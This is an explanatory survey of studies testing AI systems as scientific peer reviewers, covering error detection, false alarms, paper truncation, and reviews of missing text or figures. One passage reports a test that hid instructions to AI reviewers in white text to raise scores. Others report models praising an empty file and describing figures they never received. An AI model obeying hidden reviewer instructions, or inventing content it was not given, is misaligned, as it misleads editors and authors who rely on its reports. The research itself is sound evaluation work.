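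In Nguyen and colleagues' test, six models running in OpenAIReview found 83.3% of the errors between them. If their misses had been independent, they would have found about 99%, since the chance that all six miss an error would be the product of their separate miss rates. The gap means that some errors are hard for every model. Mueller similarly found that models share mistakes when they score papers. Combining the models' findings also brings in every model's false alarms.

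### False alarms

A reviewer that objected to every sentence would find every planted error, so a test should measure specificity as well as sensitivity. Specificity is the share of sound papers in which a reviewer correctly reports no errors. SPECS can't measure it because Biswas and colleagues report no reviews of the unaltered papers.

Hamroun's study gives a rough estimate of how often AI reviewers' verdicts are false alarms. Its four models asked for major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their reviews of published articles. If those articles count as sound and such verdicts as false alarms, specificity was 24.4% overall, ranging from zero for the harshest model to 82.5% for the most lenient. This probably understates specificity, since published articles have flaws too. But the models found the flaws planted in the study in only 17.0% to 60.5% of cases, so a demand for major revision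 is poor evidence that a model has found what is wrong with a paper.

For individual criticisms, specificity is hard to define, because AI reviews criticise every paper. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview made about 16 comments on the first ten pages of even highly regarded papers, and about 22 on weak ones. Researchers often measure precision instead, the share of a reviewer's criticisms that are right. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tested an AI error checker that found 60.0% of 90 planted mistakes, which is its sensitivity. On 60 unaltered papers, it raised 316 possible mistakes, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2%.

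Those 263 confirmed mistakes come to more than four per paper. In any test that treats published papers as free of errors, an AI reviewer may therefore look wrong for reporting a real one. To address this, Zubeldia and colleagues had models and calculation software check every flag the reviewers raised on the unaltered copies.

| | GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | GPT-5.5, long prompt | Skepthical |
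|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found, astrophysics | 60.5% | 61.3% | 70.6% |
| Planted errors found, machine learning | 63.9% | 81.1% | 76.7% |
| Flags that were false, astrophysics | 8.7% | 3.4% | 2.8% |
| Flags that were false, machine learning | 9.2% | 13.0% | 4.0% |

Skepthical, the team's own system, runs calculations in code and reads the papers that a manuscript cites. Its lead in finding errors nearly disappeared when the team gave GPT-5.5 a more concise version of the long prompt, but Skepthical rarely raised false alarms.

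Zubeldia and colleagues call the last two rows false-positive rates, which usually means one minus specificity. These rows give the share of flags that were false, which is one minus precision. With the long prompt, GPT-5.5 raised nine false flags on the 15 machine-learning papers. Specificity, measured as the share of papers with no false flag, could be anywhere from 40%, if the flags fell on nine different papers, to 93%, if they all fell on one. The long prompt cut the number of false flags from twelve to nine, but their share rose because the total number of flags fell from 131 to 69.

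AI reviewers' mathematical objections deserve the most suspicion. Checks by computer algebra and unit analysis rejected 30% of them in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, while only 3% of the general criticisms were false. Users of OpenAIReview's public website liked its comments 1.44 times as often as they disliked them, and the comments they disliked were mostly wrong or trivial in their view.

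### Who decides that a review found the error?

In nearly all of these tests, an LLM judge decides whether a review caught the planted error, and the judge can be wrong. Teo and colleagues gave their judge, OpenAI's o3, reviews of papers with no planted errors, and 99.9% of the time it correctly answered that the review had found none. When a review had caught a contradiction, the judge recognised it 86.8% of the time. If that rate holds throughout, a measured detection rate of 70% corresponds to a true rate of about 81%, so the benchmark may understate how often its reviewers catch errors.

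Other automatic judges also mostly agreed with people. Human checkers accepted 39 of 40 verdicts in SPECS. In FLAWS, the automatic scoring disagreed with the human annotators in 7 of 253 cases.

### Mistakes that authors made themselves

The rest of a paper often reveals a planted error because the paper is otherwise consistent. Authors usually believe their real mistakes and may build the rest of the paper on them. Some planted errors also read badly. In a sample of 50 contradictions from Teo and colleagues' benchmark, human raters judged that 34% didn't flow from one sentence to the next, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated.

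Teo and colleagues therefore also ran their system on papers that authors had withdrawn from a preprint server with a comment on what was wrong. Its reviews raised a similar problem for 26.1% of these papers and exactly the same problem for 16.1%. The best competing systems reached 18.5% and 9.0%. These figures are all far below the 70% for contradictions of a main claim.

Part of the drop has other causes. Most of the withdrawn papers are in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the systems were designed for machine-learning conferences. The withdrawal comments are also often vague. One said only that Lemma 9 had a flaw, and the judge did not count a review that called the proof of Lemma 9 unconvincing as an exact match. Still, the sensitivity measured on planted errors is probably closer to an upper limit than to what a journal should expect. Litvak points out that nobody knows how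 common each type of error is in real papers, so there is no reliable way to convert sensitivity on planted errors into sensitivity on real ones.

### How many would a human referee find?

SPECS, FLAWS and the contradiction benchmark have no human baseline, because no referees reviewed the altered papers. The best human figures come from a much older experiment at *The BMJ*. The journal added nine major errors to each of three clinical trial reports and asked 607 of its reviewers to assess them, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper and found on average between 2.58 and 3.0 of the errors, or about 30%.

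Current models' figures of 60% to 80% look much better, but they come from different papers with different errors. The number of errors per paper also matters. The *BMJ* reviewers faced nine major errors at once, and a referee who has found two or three can recommend rejection without looking for the rest.

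## What happens when a paper is too long for the model?

If a paper is too long for a model, the reviewing software usually cuts off the end, divides the paper among several calls to the model, or replaces part of it with a summary. In 2023 this affected ordinary journal articles. Current models can accept almost any paper in full, but some reviewing systems still leave out pages, and a model may overlook details in a long input even when all of it fits.

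### What a cut removes

An 8,000-word manuscript is about 10,700 tokens, at three quarters of a word per token. If a program keeps only the first 6,500 tokens, the model receives about 4,900 words and the other 3,100, or 39% of the paper, are dropped. The lost part will usually contain the later results, the limitations, the conclusion and any appendices.

Teo and colleagues tested their system on a collection of withdrawn papers that includes a 136-page mathematics paper. At an assumed 600 words a page, that paper has 81,600 words, or about 109,000 tokens, and the same program would keep only the first eight pages. The estimate is rough because proofs have fewer words per page than prose, but formulas use many tokens for their size.

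Teo and colleagues hid instructions to AI reviewers in 50 rejected papers, in tiny white type after the conclusion, to see whether the hidden text would raise the scores. One of the systems they tested keeps only 6,500 tokens of a paper, which usually excludes the conclusion, so they had to add the hidden text directly to that system's input.

### The input limit in 2023

Liang and colleagues built their pipeline for a version of GPT-4 that could handle 8,192 tokens in one call, including the reply. They reserved 6,500 for the paper, which left about 1,700 for the instructions and the review. The program first added the title, the abstract and the captions of figures and tables, then the main text until the 6,500 tokens ran out. GPT-4 could therefore receive the caption of a late figure without the paragraphs that discussed it, and it never received the figures themselves.

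The average ICLR paper in the study had 5,841 tokens, short enough for GPT-4 to receive in full. The average Nature-family paper had 12,444, and GPT-4 received just over half of it, although Liang and colleagues describe their pipeline as commenting on full PDFs.

Truncation seems to have done little harm to GPT-4's agreement with referees. The overlap between GPT-4's comments and a referee's was 8.4 percentage points lower on Nature-family papers than on ICLR papers. The overlap between two human referees, who had the whole paper, was also lower on Nature-family papers, by 6.7 percentage points. Truncation can therefore explain at most a small part of GPT-4's difference.

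Teo and colleagues ran the same pipeline on GPT-4.1 and kept the 6,500-token cut that an earlier model had required, although GPT-4.1 accepts about a million tokens. The pipeline's input averaged 6,517 tokens per paper, so the cut probably applied to most papers. Comparisons with this pipeline can therefore make a newer system look better than it is, because the pipeline reviews papers with part of the text missing.

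Teo and colleagues blame the truncation for the pipeline's failure to tell strong papers from weak ones. The pipeline gives no scores, so they had GPT-4.1 infer a score from the text of each review and compared these with the referees' scores. The correlation was 0.36 for NeurIPS papers, 0.17 for ICML papers and −0.01 for ICLR papers. But having the whole paper is evidently not enough, because AgentReview, which simulates a panel of referees and reads the appendix as well as the main text, did no better overall, with correlations of 0.17, 0.01 and 0.20 for the same conferences.

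### Splitting the paper among several calls

D'Arcy, Hope and colleagues (2024), in *MARG*, kept the 8,192-token GPT-4 but divided the whole paper among several copies of the model, called workers. Their program splits the paper at paragraph breaks and labels each paragraph with its number and section. Since a worker can't hold more than 8,192 tokens, the 8,000-word manuscript would need at least two workers and the 136-page paper at least fourteen.

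Another copy, the leader, runs the review by sending messages to the workers and collecting their answers. A third kind of copy, the expert, has a special prompt. In the group that reviews experiments, the expert designs the experiments it would expect from the paper's main claims, and the group compares these with the ones the authors ran. D'Arcy and colleagues added this step because GPT-4 seldom noticed missing experiments without it, though it could criticise bad ones. Two more groups review clarity and impact.

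A new group of copies then checks each comment against the paper and rewrites, splits or deletes it. Checking matters more when the paper is in pieces, because a copy that has only the introduction may generate a comment that the paper has no experiments. That mistake is found only when a copy with the experiments checks the comment.

The conversations also created a length problem, because every message takes up space. The program deletes all but the three latest messages from a worker's history. From the leader's history, it deletes the older replies but keeps everything the leader has sent. Some conversations also got stuck, with the leader thanking the workers and the workers replying "you're welcome", until the program detected the repeated message and intervened.

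D'Arcy and colleagues compared MARG with simpler systems on 30 papers. They used GPT-4 to match each system's comments with the referees' comments, and calculated the system's coverage and hit rate from the matches.

| Reviewer | Text it receives | Comments | Coverage | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues' pipeline | Beginning of the paper | 4.0 | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| One-line prompt | Each piece separately | 19.7 | 7.4% | 1.4% |
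| Detailed prompt | Each piece separately | 11.6 | 10.6% | 4.6% |
| Detailed prompt, with a leader and workers | All pieces, through messages | 8.5 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| MARG | All pieces, through messages | 19.8 | 15.8% | 4.4% |
| Human referee | Whole paper | 4.7 | 9.4% | 12.0% |

MARG had the highest coverage, but little of that came from reading the whole paper. The detailed prompt was also run on every piece of the paper, and its coverage was only one percentage point higher than the truncating pipeline's, even though it made almost three times as many comments. Letting the copies of the model talk to each other lowered coverage from 10.6% to 8.5%. Coverage rose with the specialised groups and the checking step, and without the checking step MARG's coverage was 11.9%.

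The matching rule also helped MARG, because a comment counted only if it was at least as specific as the referee's. Under a looser rule, the pipeline that truncated papers had very high coverage. Its comments were often on the right subject but vague, which may be due to the prompt as much as to the missing pages.

Nine researchers then rated the reviews without knowing which system had written them. They judged 3.7 of MARG's 17.1 comments per paper to be good, compared with 1.7 of 16.1 for the one-line prompt and 0.3 of 3.9 for the truncating pipeline. MARG also produced 8.1 bad comments per paper, and six of the nine researchers called its reviews "way too long".

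The process used 1.24 million input tokens per paper, 167 times as many as the truncating pipeline, and took about an hour longer. It also did not recover figures and tables, which the model never received, or equations that the conversion to text had garbled. D'Arcy and colleagues suspect that this is partly why the clarity group did worst, since it had to separate the paper's real clarity problems from the many that the conversion had introduced.

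### The AAAI-26 window

By the AAAI pilot in autumn 2025, the limit was almost fifty times higher. GPT-5's window held 400,000 tokens. The reply, including the reasoning the model writes before its answer, could take up to 128,000 of them, which left Biswas and colleagues at least 272,000 for input.

A 9,000-word paper came to 12,000 tokens. The model received it twice, once in the PDF and once in a separate transcription, and the two copies together took up only about 9% of the available input.

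Page images were harder to predict, so the team resampled them all to 250 dots per inch. A few papers contained unusual graphics formats, so the team converted those PDFs by hand and ran them again.

Very long papers could still have caused trouble. For the 136-page paper, 272,000 tokens come to 2,000 per page. The two copies of the text would take 1,600 of those, leaving 400 for the page image and a share of the instructions and the notes from earlier rounds. That is probably too little, so the system would have had to drop either the images or one copy of the text.

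*MMReview* (Gao, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that lets researchers give a model the same paper in three forms: plain text, text with the figures and tables as images, and an image of every page. It contains 240 papers from 17 fields.

Gao and colleagues chose papers by having a language model summarise each candidate twice, once from the abstract and once from the full text, and favouring those whose two summaries differed most. The body of such a paper adds a lot to the abstract, so a program that cuts the body should do especially badly on it.

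### What else uses tokens

A paper's text can be a small part of what a model processes. The main reviewer in Teo and colleagues' system reads at most ten pages, three times. At 600 words a page, ten pages of text is about 8,000 tokens, or 24,000 for three readings, but the main reviewer used 122,541 input tokens. Most of the rest must have been page images, instructions and material repeated from the earlier readings.

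Summarising the appendix with a smaller model took another 66,521 tokens, and an optional search of related literature took 312,767. These totals cover several calls, so no single call was necessarily close to its limit. But token use grows quickly when the system also consults other papers, and an AI reviewer that opens supplementary files or runs code adds those results to its context window too.

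### Systems that still leave pages out

Teo and colleagues' main reviewer receives the appendix only as a summary, which it uses to check whether the appendix already answers a criticism. The instructions for the summary list experiments and implementation details but not proofs, so a mistake in an appendix proof could easily go unnoticed.

In their test on withdrawn papers, Teo and colleagues used only the 211 of 245 papers that had 30 pages or fewer, explaining that many of the longer ones would not fit the systems' context limits. But the text of a 30-page paper is only about 24,000 tokens by the estimate above, and even the 136-page paper would take up about a quarter of the AAAI window as plain text. The limit seems to come mostly from systems designed for ten-page conference papers.

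Excluding the 34 papers affects the main result only moderately. If the system had missed the problem in all of them, its detection rate for similar problems would have been 22.4% instead of 26.1%.

### Does accuracy fall as papers get longer?

Even when a whole paper fits in the context window, a model may not use all of it equally well. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer. The models answered best when that document was near the beginning or end, and worst when it was in the middle. The middle of a scientific paper usually contains the methods and experiments, where many errors occur.

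The models in that study are old, and answering a question is different from reviewing. But Teo and colleagues observed something similar while developing their system in 2025. A model's understanding got worse as its input grew, which was one reason they capped the main text at ten pages.

Their results on withdrawn papers also fall with length, but the cap could be the cause. If the reviewer received only the first ten pages of each paper and the errors were spread evenly through the text, about 40% of the errors in a 25-page paper would be on pages the reviewer read. The last column below assumes that the system found errors on those pages at the same rate as in short papers.

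| Length | Papers | Similar problem found | Expected from the ten-page cap alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 pages | 90 | 32.2% | 32.2% |
| 11–20 pages | 79 | 25.3% | 21% |
| 21–30 pages | 42 | 14.3% | 13% |

The cap alone would produce a drop at least as large as the observed one, so these results are not evidence that the model read long papers less carefully. They are also noisy, since the last row is based on six successes. Under the stricter standard, which required exactly the same problem, the rate was about 18% for each of the two shorter groups and 9.5% for the longest.

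The rate also fell among the 105 mathematics papers alone, from 35.1% to 21.7% to 13.6%, so differences between subjects don't explain the drop. A better test would insert the same errors at different points in papers of different lengths and give the model every page.

An experiment on planted contradictions comes closer to separating the two effects. Teo and colleagues moved the old GPT-4 pipeline to Claude Sonnet 4 and removed the 6,500-token cutoff at the same time. With one review per paper, the share of contradictions found rose from 6.4% to 16.4%, but the experiment doesn't show how much the new model and the extra text each contributed.

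Teo and colleagues' own system, which runs on the same Claude model, found 28.3% with one review. Both systems used at most the first ten pages, so the difference must come from how they presented and processed the text. One wrote its review in a single step from extracted text, while the other received the PDF, including page images, and made an outline and critical notes before writing.

When Teo and colleagues merged the three prompts into one, the system found about 3.5 percentage points fewer contradictions and cost about two thirds less. They conclude that the gain comes from telling the model to understand the paper before judging it, rather than from reading it three times. The page images may also have helped, because the pipeline that did worse had none.

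### Reading question by question

*TreeReview* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that models miss details in long inputs. It breaks the review into small questions and looks up the relevant passages for each one, so the model never has to answer a detailed question from the whole paper.

The system first builds a tree of questions. The root is the task of reviewing the paper, which the model divides into up to five broad questions, such as whether the method is sound or the work is new. Each of these can lead to four narrower questions, and each of those to three more, so the lowest level can have up to 60 questions. At this stage the model has only the title, abstract and table of contents. Chang and colleagues withhold the rest so that the questions don't simply follow whatever passage the model is reading.

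The system then answers the questions from the bottom up:

1. It cuts the paper into pieces of 1,024 tokens. For each of the lowest questions, a small model picks the three pieces most relevant to it, and the main model answers from those pieces alone, citing its evidence. Each answer therefore draws on about 3,000 tokens.
2. The model combines the answers to the narrow questions into an answer to the broader one above them. If they aren't enough, it can add up to two follow-up questions. This happened for 38.5% of the questions above the lowest level and added about 26 questions per review.
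3. At the root, the model writes the review from the full paper and the answers to the broad questions.

Because of the last step, the paper still has to fit into the context window. The experiment's main model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, accepts about a million tokens, so this was not a problem. The experiment therefore tested whether the model made better use of papers it could already read whole.

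Chang and colleagues took 40 papers from ICLR 2024 and 40 from NeurIPS 2023. For each paper, they merged the referees' criticisms into one list and had Gemini 2.5 Pro match the AI comments to it. All four systems in the table ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| System | Hit rate | Coverage | Tokens per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt, no question tree | 13.5% | 15.8% | – |
| TreeReview without follow-up questions | 26.1% | 19.6% | – |
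| TreeReview | 32.1% | 21.7% | 458,968 |
| MARG | 13.4% | 24.0% | 2,314,052 |

The question tree more than doubled the direct prompt's hit rate and raised coverage by about six points. MARG still covered slightly more of the referees' criticisms, but it made many more comments that no referee had made and used five times as many tokens. The tree also brought the model's ratings closer to the referees'. The average gap in the overall rating fell from 1.88 points with the direct prompt to 1.17.

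People saw a smaller difference between the two elaborate systems, TreeReview and MARG. Five experienced reviewers compared pairs of outputs on 20 papers, with two judging each pair. They preferred TreeReview's comments to MARG's in 23 of 40 judgements (57.5%), a margin that could easily be chance. TreeReview did better against a detailed prompt with step-by-step reviewing guidelines and examples, winning 66.25% of comparisons of full reviews.

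The question tree clearly helped, but the experiment doesn't show that shortening the model's input was the reason, because the direct prompt lacked both the short extracts and the questions. A model given the whole paper along with each question might have done just as well, since the questions direct its attention to points that a general request for a review would miss. If long inputs are the problem, the tree should help most on the longest papers, but Chang and colleagues didn't report results by paper length.

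### Length and scores

Length could affect a model's scores even if the model reads every page carefully. A model that associates length with thoroughness would rate long papers too highly. Higher AI scores for long papers wouldn't prove this bias, because longer papers may contain more evidence and deserve better scores. To show bias, the AI scores would have to rise more steeply with length than referees' scores for the same papers.

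At conferences, most of the variation in length comes from the appendices, since the page limit keeps the main texts similar in length. Macharla Vasu and colleagues removed the appendices before their models scored the ICLR 2026 papers, so a preference for length is unlikely to explain much of Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with referees in that study. Journals have much looser limits, so a journal would need to check whether AI scores rise with paper length before using them.

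## Will a model review text and figures it was never given?

Yes, and the review may not show that anything was missing. In 2024 one reviewing system praised the methodology of an empty file. In 2026 two open-weight models wrote reviews from text alone, and half of those reviews described figures the models had not been given. The newest models use the whole paper in their criticisms, but in a test of three of them, deleting the experiments lowered scores by less than 10 points out of 100.

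### Why missing text doesn't stop a review

AI reviewers are usually told to write a complete review, with a summary, strengths, weaknesses and a rating. If the instructions don't cover missing pages, the model is still most likely to write a full review. It can fill much of the review with stock phrases and infer the rest from whatever remains in the input. For example, a title gives the topic, and a caption that mentions accuracy and model size implies a plot with two axes, so the model can criticize the axis labels without seeing the figure.

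Instructions can make a model more likely to review text it was never given. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?*, built a GPT-4o system that stored five papers and retrieved the passages closest to each question. Their prompt told the model not to answer "I don't know". They reduced one paper, on anonymity in decentralised computing, to its title and asked whether the paper addressed an important question. The model described a method for recognising nested names in Chinese text, which came from the abstract of another paper in the batch.

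Once the abstract was restored, the model's answer was about the right paper, and adding the introduction or the full text hardly changed it. Li and colleagues interpret this as the model failing to use the extra text. But this is one example, and an abstract is enough to answer a question about a paper's background and importance.

### The empty file and the partial papers

In *Are We There Yet?*, Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave three reviewing systems, all running on GPT-4o, different amounts of a paper to review. The systems were the pipeline Liang and colleagues built in 2023, the reviewer inside AI Scientist (a program that automates research), and AgentReview, the simulated panel of referees.

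Ye and colleagues first gave the three systems an empty file. Liang and colleagues' 2023 pipeline wrote a fluent review that credited the paper with "a novel methodology" and called it well written. The other two systems reported that the file was empty. Ye and colleagues then gave all three systems papers from ICLR 2024 in three versions: the title only, the title with the abstract and introduction, and the whole paper. Liang and colleagues' pipeline gives no rating, so Ye and colleagues trained a model on real reviews to estimate one from a review's text. The ratings run from 1 to 10.

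| Input | 2023 pipeline | AI Scientist | AgentReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 4.35 | 2.96 | 4.83 |
| Title, abstract and introduction | 5.11 | 3.36 | 5.76 |
| Whole paper | 5.34 | 3.41 | 5.82 |

The two systems that had recognised an empty file still rated papers from a title alone. On average, they rated a title at least as high as 42% of full papers. Adding the abstract and introduction closed 77% to 94% of the gap between the ratings for the title and the full paper, and the rest of the paper changed the average rating by at most 0.23 points. Ye and colleagues repeated the test with three open-weight models, and each gave the introduction-only versions an average rating more than 95% as high as that of the full papers. Llama 3.1 rated them higher than the full papers.

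Ye and colleagues conclude that the systems give similar ratings whether or not the paper is complete. The average ratings are similar, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. If papers fall short of their introductions as often as they exceed them, a careful reader of the full papers would raise some ratings and lower others, and end up with the same average as someone who guessed sensibly from the introductions alone.

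The spread of the ratings is more informative. If the body supplied a lot of information that the introduction lacked, and the systems used it, ratings should vary more when the systems see full papers. Ye and colleagues give a margin beside each average that looks like the spread between papers. When the systems received whole papers instead of introduction-only versions, this margin went from 0.58 to 0.60 for the 2023 pipeline, from 0.80 to 0.91 for AI Scientist and from 0.42 to 0.38 for AgentReview. This is consistent with the systems making little use of the body.

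An introduction states the problem, the method and usually the main results, so a model or a human referee could form a fair first impression from it. But it is the authors' account of their own work. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) makes the same point about abstracts, where a model can detect a claim of originality but cannot verify it. A referee has to find out whether the evidence supports the introduction, and a human who received only the introduction would ask for the rest.

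### Scoring from the abstract alone

One can test whether a model's scores depend on a paper's full text by comparing how well they agree with human judgements with and without it. In most of these comparisons, the full text improves agreement only slightly.

In *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026) used 58 journal articles that a university department had rated internally. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored each article 30 times from the abstract and 30 times from the full text. The scores correlated moderately with the department's ratings, and neither input was consistently better, though 58 articles are too few to detect a modest advantage for either. Langfeldt and colleagues argue that a score a model can produce from an abstract is a guess rather than an evaluation.

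GPT-4o's written reports were also similar whether it received only the abstract or the full text. On a scale where 1 means identical, abstract-only and full-text reports on the same article scored between 0.89 and 0.97, while repeated reports from the same full text scored between 0.92 and 0.97. Some abstract-only reports criticized parts of the article the model hadn't received. One asked for more detail on the sample size, the participants and the coding of the data, all of which the article describes.

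Rankings show a slightly clearer benefit from the full text. In *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026), a model ranked 100 papers by comparing them with one another, and the test counted how many of the papers that human scores placed near the acceptance line the model also placed there. When the borderline group had 20 papers, the model found about eight from the full text and six from the abstracts, against four by chance. When it had 50, the model found about 35 and 33, against 25 by chance. *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026) reports a slight improvement from the full text that was not statistically significant.

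*ReviewGuard* (2026) describes a model trained to rank papers by their later impact. On 1,000 papers that were first rejected and later published, its rank correlation was 0.776 when given the title, abstract and a truncated body, and 0.741 when given only the title and abstract. Topic and writing style may explain much of both correlations, since fashionable subjects attract citations regardless of the quality of the work.

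More text can also raise scores without making them more accurate. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) found that models generally gave health and life science articles higher scores from the full text than from the abstract, and notes that other studies found no gain in accuracy. It suggests that a model that can't assess a complex method may treat a long description of it as a sign of quality.

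These results show that good agreement with human scores is poor evidence that a model used the body of a paper. They don't prove that models ignore the body, because disagreement among human referees also limits how much the full text could improve a model's agreement with them.

### Deleting the experiments in 2026

*PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) is the closest current equivalent of the 2024 test. It used 60 papers in machine learning, computer vision and computational linguistics, all posted after the models' training data ended. Nguyen and Bagci removed the experiments section and every table from one copy of each paper, then had Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 rate the original and the cut version from 0 to 100.

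Nguyen and Bagci had decided in advance to include a model in their main analysis only if this cut lowered a paper's score by at least 10 points. None of the three models met that threshold, although a paper without any evidence should surely lose more than that.

A small drop in the score doesn't prove that the review overlooked missing material. In another version of the papers, Nguyen and Bagci altered five numbers so that they contradicted the rest of the text. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, yet the scores fell by at most about 3 points. The written criticism reflected the changes far more than the scores did. The 2024 test compared only ratings, so it may have underestimated how much those systems' reviews responded to missing material.

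Current models also draw on late pages when they criticise a paper. In *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026) had two OpenAI models (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5) review 800 papers with appendices of at least 15 pages. Each model then named the section or sections behind each weakness it had raised. For nearly every model and conference, at least half of the weaknesses drew on the appendix, alone or together with the main text, compared with below 30% for GPT-5. One review objected that an equation in the main text weighted a term differently from two of the appendices, a criticism that no one could make from the introduction alone.

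The exact shares are uncertain because the models did the attribution themselves. Ghosh and colleagues regard the pattern as a fault, since human referees concentrated on a paper's main ideas and drew only 8.4% of the weaknesses they raised from appendices. But the pattern does show that these models don't review only the abstract.

### Figures the model never received

Figures are lost more easily than text, because a program that extracts the words from a PDF omits the images. The captions and the sentences that discuss the figures remain.

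Deng and colleagues gave all 18 models in CoCoReviewBench only the text of each paper. Every model still produced some comments about figures, though fewer than one per 20 papers. DeepReviewer-14B wrote that a paper's Figure 8 "lacks clear axis labels and scaling information". Qwen3-32B wrote that the examples in two figures had too little variety. Gemini 3 Pro, which had a figure's caption but not its plots, wrote that the caption mentioned a z-axis although the plots were two-dimensional.

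Deng and colleagues suspect that models comment on figures they were never given because their training data pairs human reviews with only the text of the papers. About 23% of the human reviews in their collection comment on a figure or table, and the referees had the figures in front of them. Deng and colleagues left the figure comments out when they trained their own reviewer.

Alharbi found a far higher rate with two older models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, on ICLR 2026 submissions. Half of the text-only reviews described figures the models did not have. The review form is a likely reason for the difference, because it had a separate field for critiquing figures or tables, with an instruction to write "not assessable" if the figures were unavailable. The models often filled the field anyway. Some of those descriptions may merely restate captions, but a reader would take them for observations.

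With the ordinary reviewing prompt, Qwen and Pixtral found fewer of Alharbi's planted errors when they had the figures as well as the text. Qwen's detection rate fell from 11% to 6%, and Pixtral's fell from 18% to 14%. Scores rose with the figures, by 0.5 to 0.9 points for Qwen and 0.1 to 0.2 for Pixtral. Some of the errors were false descriptions of a figure, which could be detected only by checking the image, and neither model caught those reliably.

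Human readers may prefer reviews that use figures. In *Multimodal Peer Review Simulation with Actionable To-Do Recommendations for Community-Aware Manuscript Revisions* (2025), five researchers preferred a system given both text and images to a text-only version in 68% of comparisons on 30 papers. The text-only reviews they preferred tended to focus on technical details.

Stronger models also describe missing images outside peer review. In *Mirage*, Asadi (2026) reports that frontier models readily wrote detailed descriptions of images they had not received, including medical findings, and scored surprisingly well on image benchmarks without the images. Their scores dropped markedly when Asadi explicitly told them to guess without the image.

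The latest reviewing models have not been tested on missing or swapped figures. Ghosh and colleagues came close when they gave GPT-6 Astra the extracted text of 100 ICLR 2027 submissions without the images, but they recorded only which section each weakness came from and did not count comments on unseen figures.

### Checks for unseen content

An organiser can catch the crudest failures before the model writes anything. A program can compare the length of the text being sent with that of the manuscript, and check that the last heading and every figure are included. These checks would have stopped the review of the empty file.

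The check has to cover whatever software sits between the PDF and the model. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, usually opens a PDF by running a text-extraction command. Ghosh and colleagues explain that by default it passes only about 10,000 tokens of a command's output to the model. It keeps the beginning and the end, drops the middle, and inserts a note with the number of tokens removed. A 9,000-word paper would therefore lose about 1,500 words from the middle at first, though the model can fetch them with another command. When Ghosh and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra in Codex, more than half of the weaknesses it listed came from appendix material, so it evidently looked up more of the paper.

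Text can also drop out of the context window during a review. In Kim and colleagues' study of Nature-family papers, AI reviewers made 37 criticisms about missing material that was in the paper. Kim and colleagues attribute these errors to the agents summarising earlier material once the window fills up. Misreading could explain some of the cases equally well. A log of what the window held when the model wrote each comment would show whether the text was still there.

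The prompt should name anything that is missing. Asadi's result suggests that an explicit statement changes how a model answers, while Alharbi's shows that an instruction in a form isn't always enough. It is safer to delete the figures field when the model has no figures and to let the model answer that it can't assess a point, which is the reverse of what Li and colleagues' prompt did.

Each comment should also point to a passage, and a location alone isn't enough, since Alharbi's form asked for one with every weakness and DeepReviewer's complaint about axis labels named Figure 8. A quotation is harder to fake, because a program can search for it in the exact text the model received and flag the comment if the words aren't there. For a comment on a figure, the program can check whether the image was part of the input. If a comment says something is missing, there is no passage to quote,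 so a person or a second program has to search the complete manuscript, including the pages the model didn't receive.

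## How often do AI reviews make false claims about the paper?

AI reviews made fewer false claims than human reviews in two studies that checked both. In one, human reviews averaged 0.32 false claims each and AI reviews between 0.03 and 0.17, but that study counted only plain contradictions of the paper. When scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, AI reviews averaged about 0.7 wrong or unclear criticisms. AAAI-26 participants also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors than the human ones.

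### What counts as a false claim

A false claim is one that the manuscript contradicts or does not support. For example, "The authors test on one dataset" is false if they test on four. "One dataset is too few" is a judgement, so it does not count as a false claim, even if it is harsh or mistaken.

In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) sorted false claims into nine categories adapted from earlier work on hallucination. They confirmed eleven real cases in reviews from NeurIPS 2024, covering eight of the nine categories. They treat the reviews as human-written, although a 2024 referee could have had help from a model.

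| Category | What goes wrong | Real case |
|---|---|---|
| Number | A figure differs from the paper's | The referee asked why a threshold was 0.5 and not 0.7, but the authors had set it to 0.2 |
| Entity | A name is wrong | The referee named the language model as phi-3, but the authors used Phi-2 |
| False concatenation | Facts about two things run together | The referee misread "maximax" as "minimax" and accused the authors of contradicting themselves |
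| Attribution failure | The review credits the wrong source or misreports a result | The referee wrote that a figure showed only the addition of an object, but it also showed removals and swaps |
| Overgeneralization | The review claims more than the evidence supports | The referee called the findings broadly applicable, but the authors had tested only image generation |
| Reasoning error | The review draws a wrong conclusion | The referee wrote that the method minimizes a quantity that it maximizes |
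| Hyperbole | The review exaggerates | The referee wrote that most rival methods were less accurate, but many were more accurate |
| Temporal | The time or the degree of certainty is wrong, such as "will" for "might" | None among the eleven |
| Context-based meaning | The review misuses a term | The referee called evidence lower bounds "upper bounds" |

The misread "maximax" matters much more than the wrong version number of a language model, which hardly matters, because the referee based a criticism on the misreading and the authors had to answer an objection to something they hadn't written. Duarte, Tufts and colleagues note in *Sem-Detect* (2026) that ICLR's 2026 guidelines treat false claims in a review as a violation of its code of ethics.

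Overgeneralization is probably most common in a review's opening summary. Dolan mentions an analysis of AI-written research summaries in which chatbots overgeneralized findings more often than human experts did, and newer models produced up to 73% more broad generalizations. Authors are less likely to object to a summary that overstates their findings than to a mistaken criticism, so such errors may go unreported.

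### False statements that something is missing

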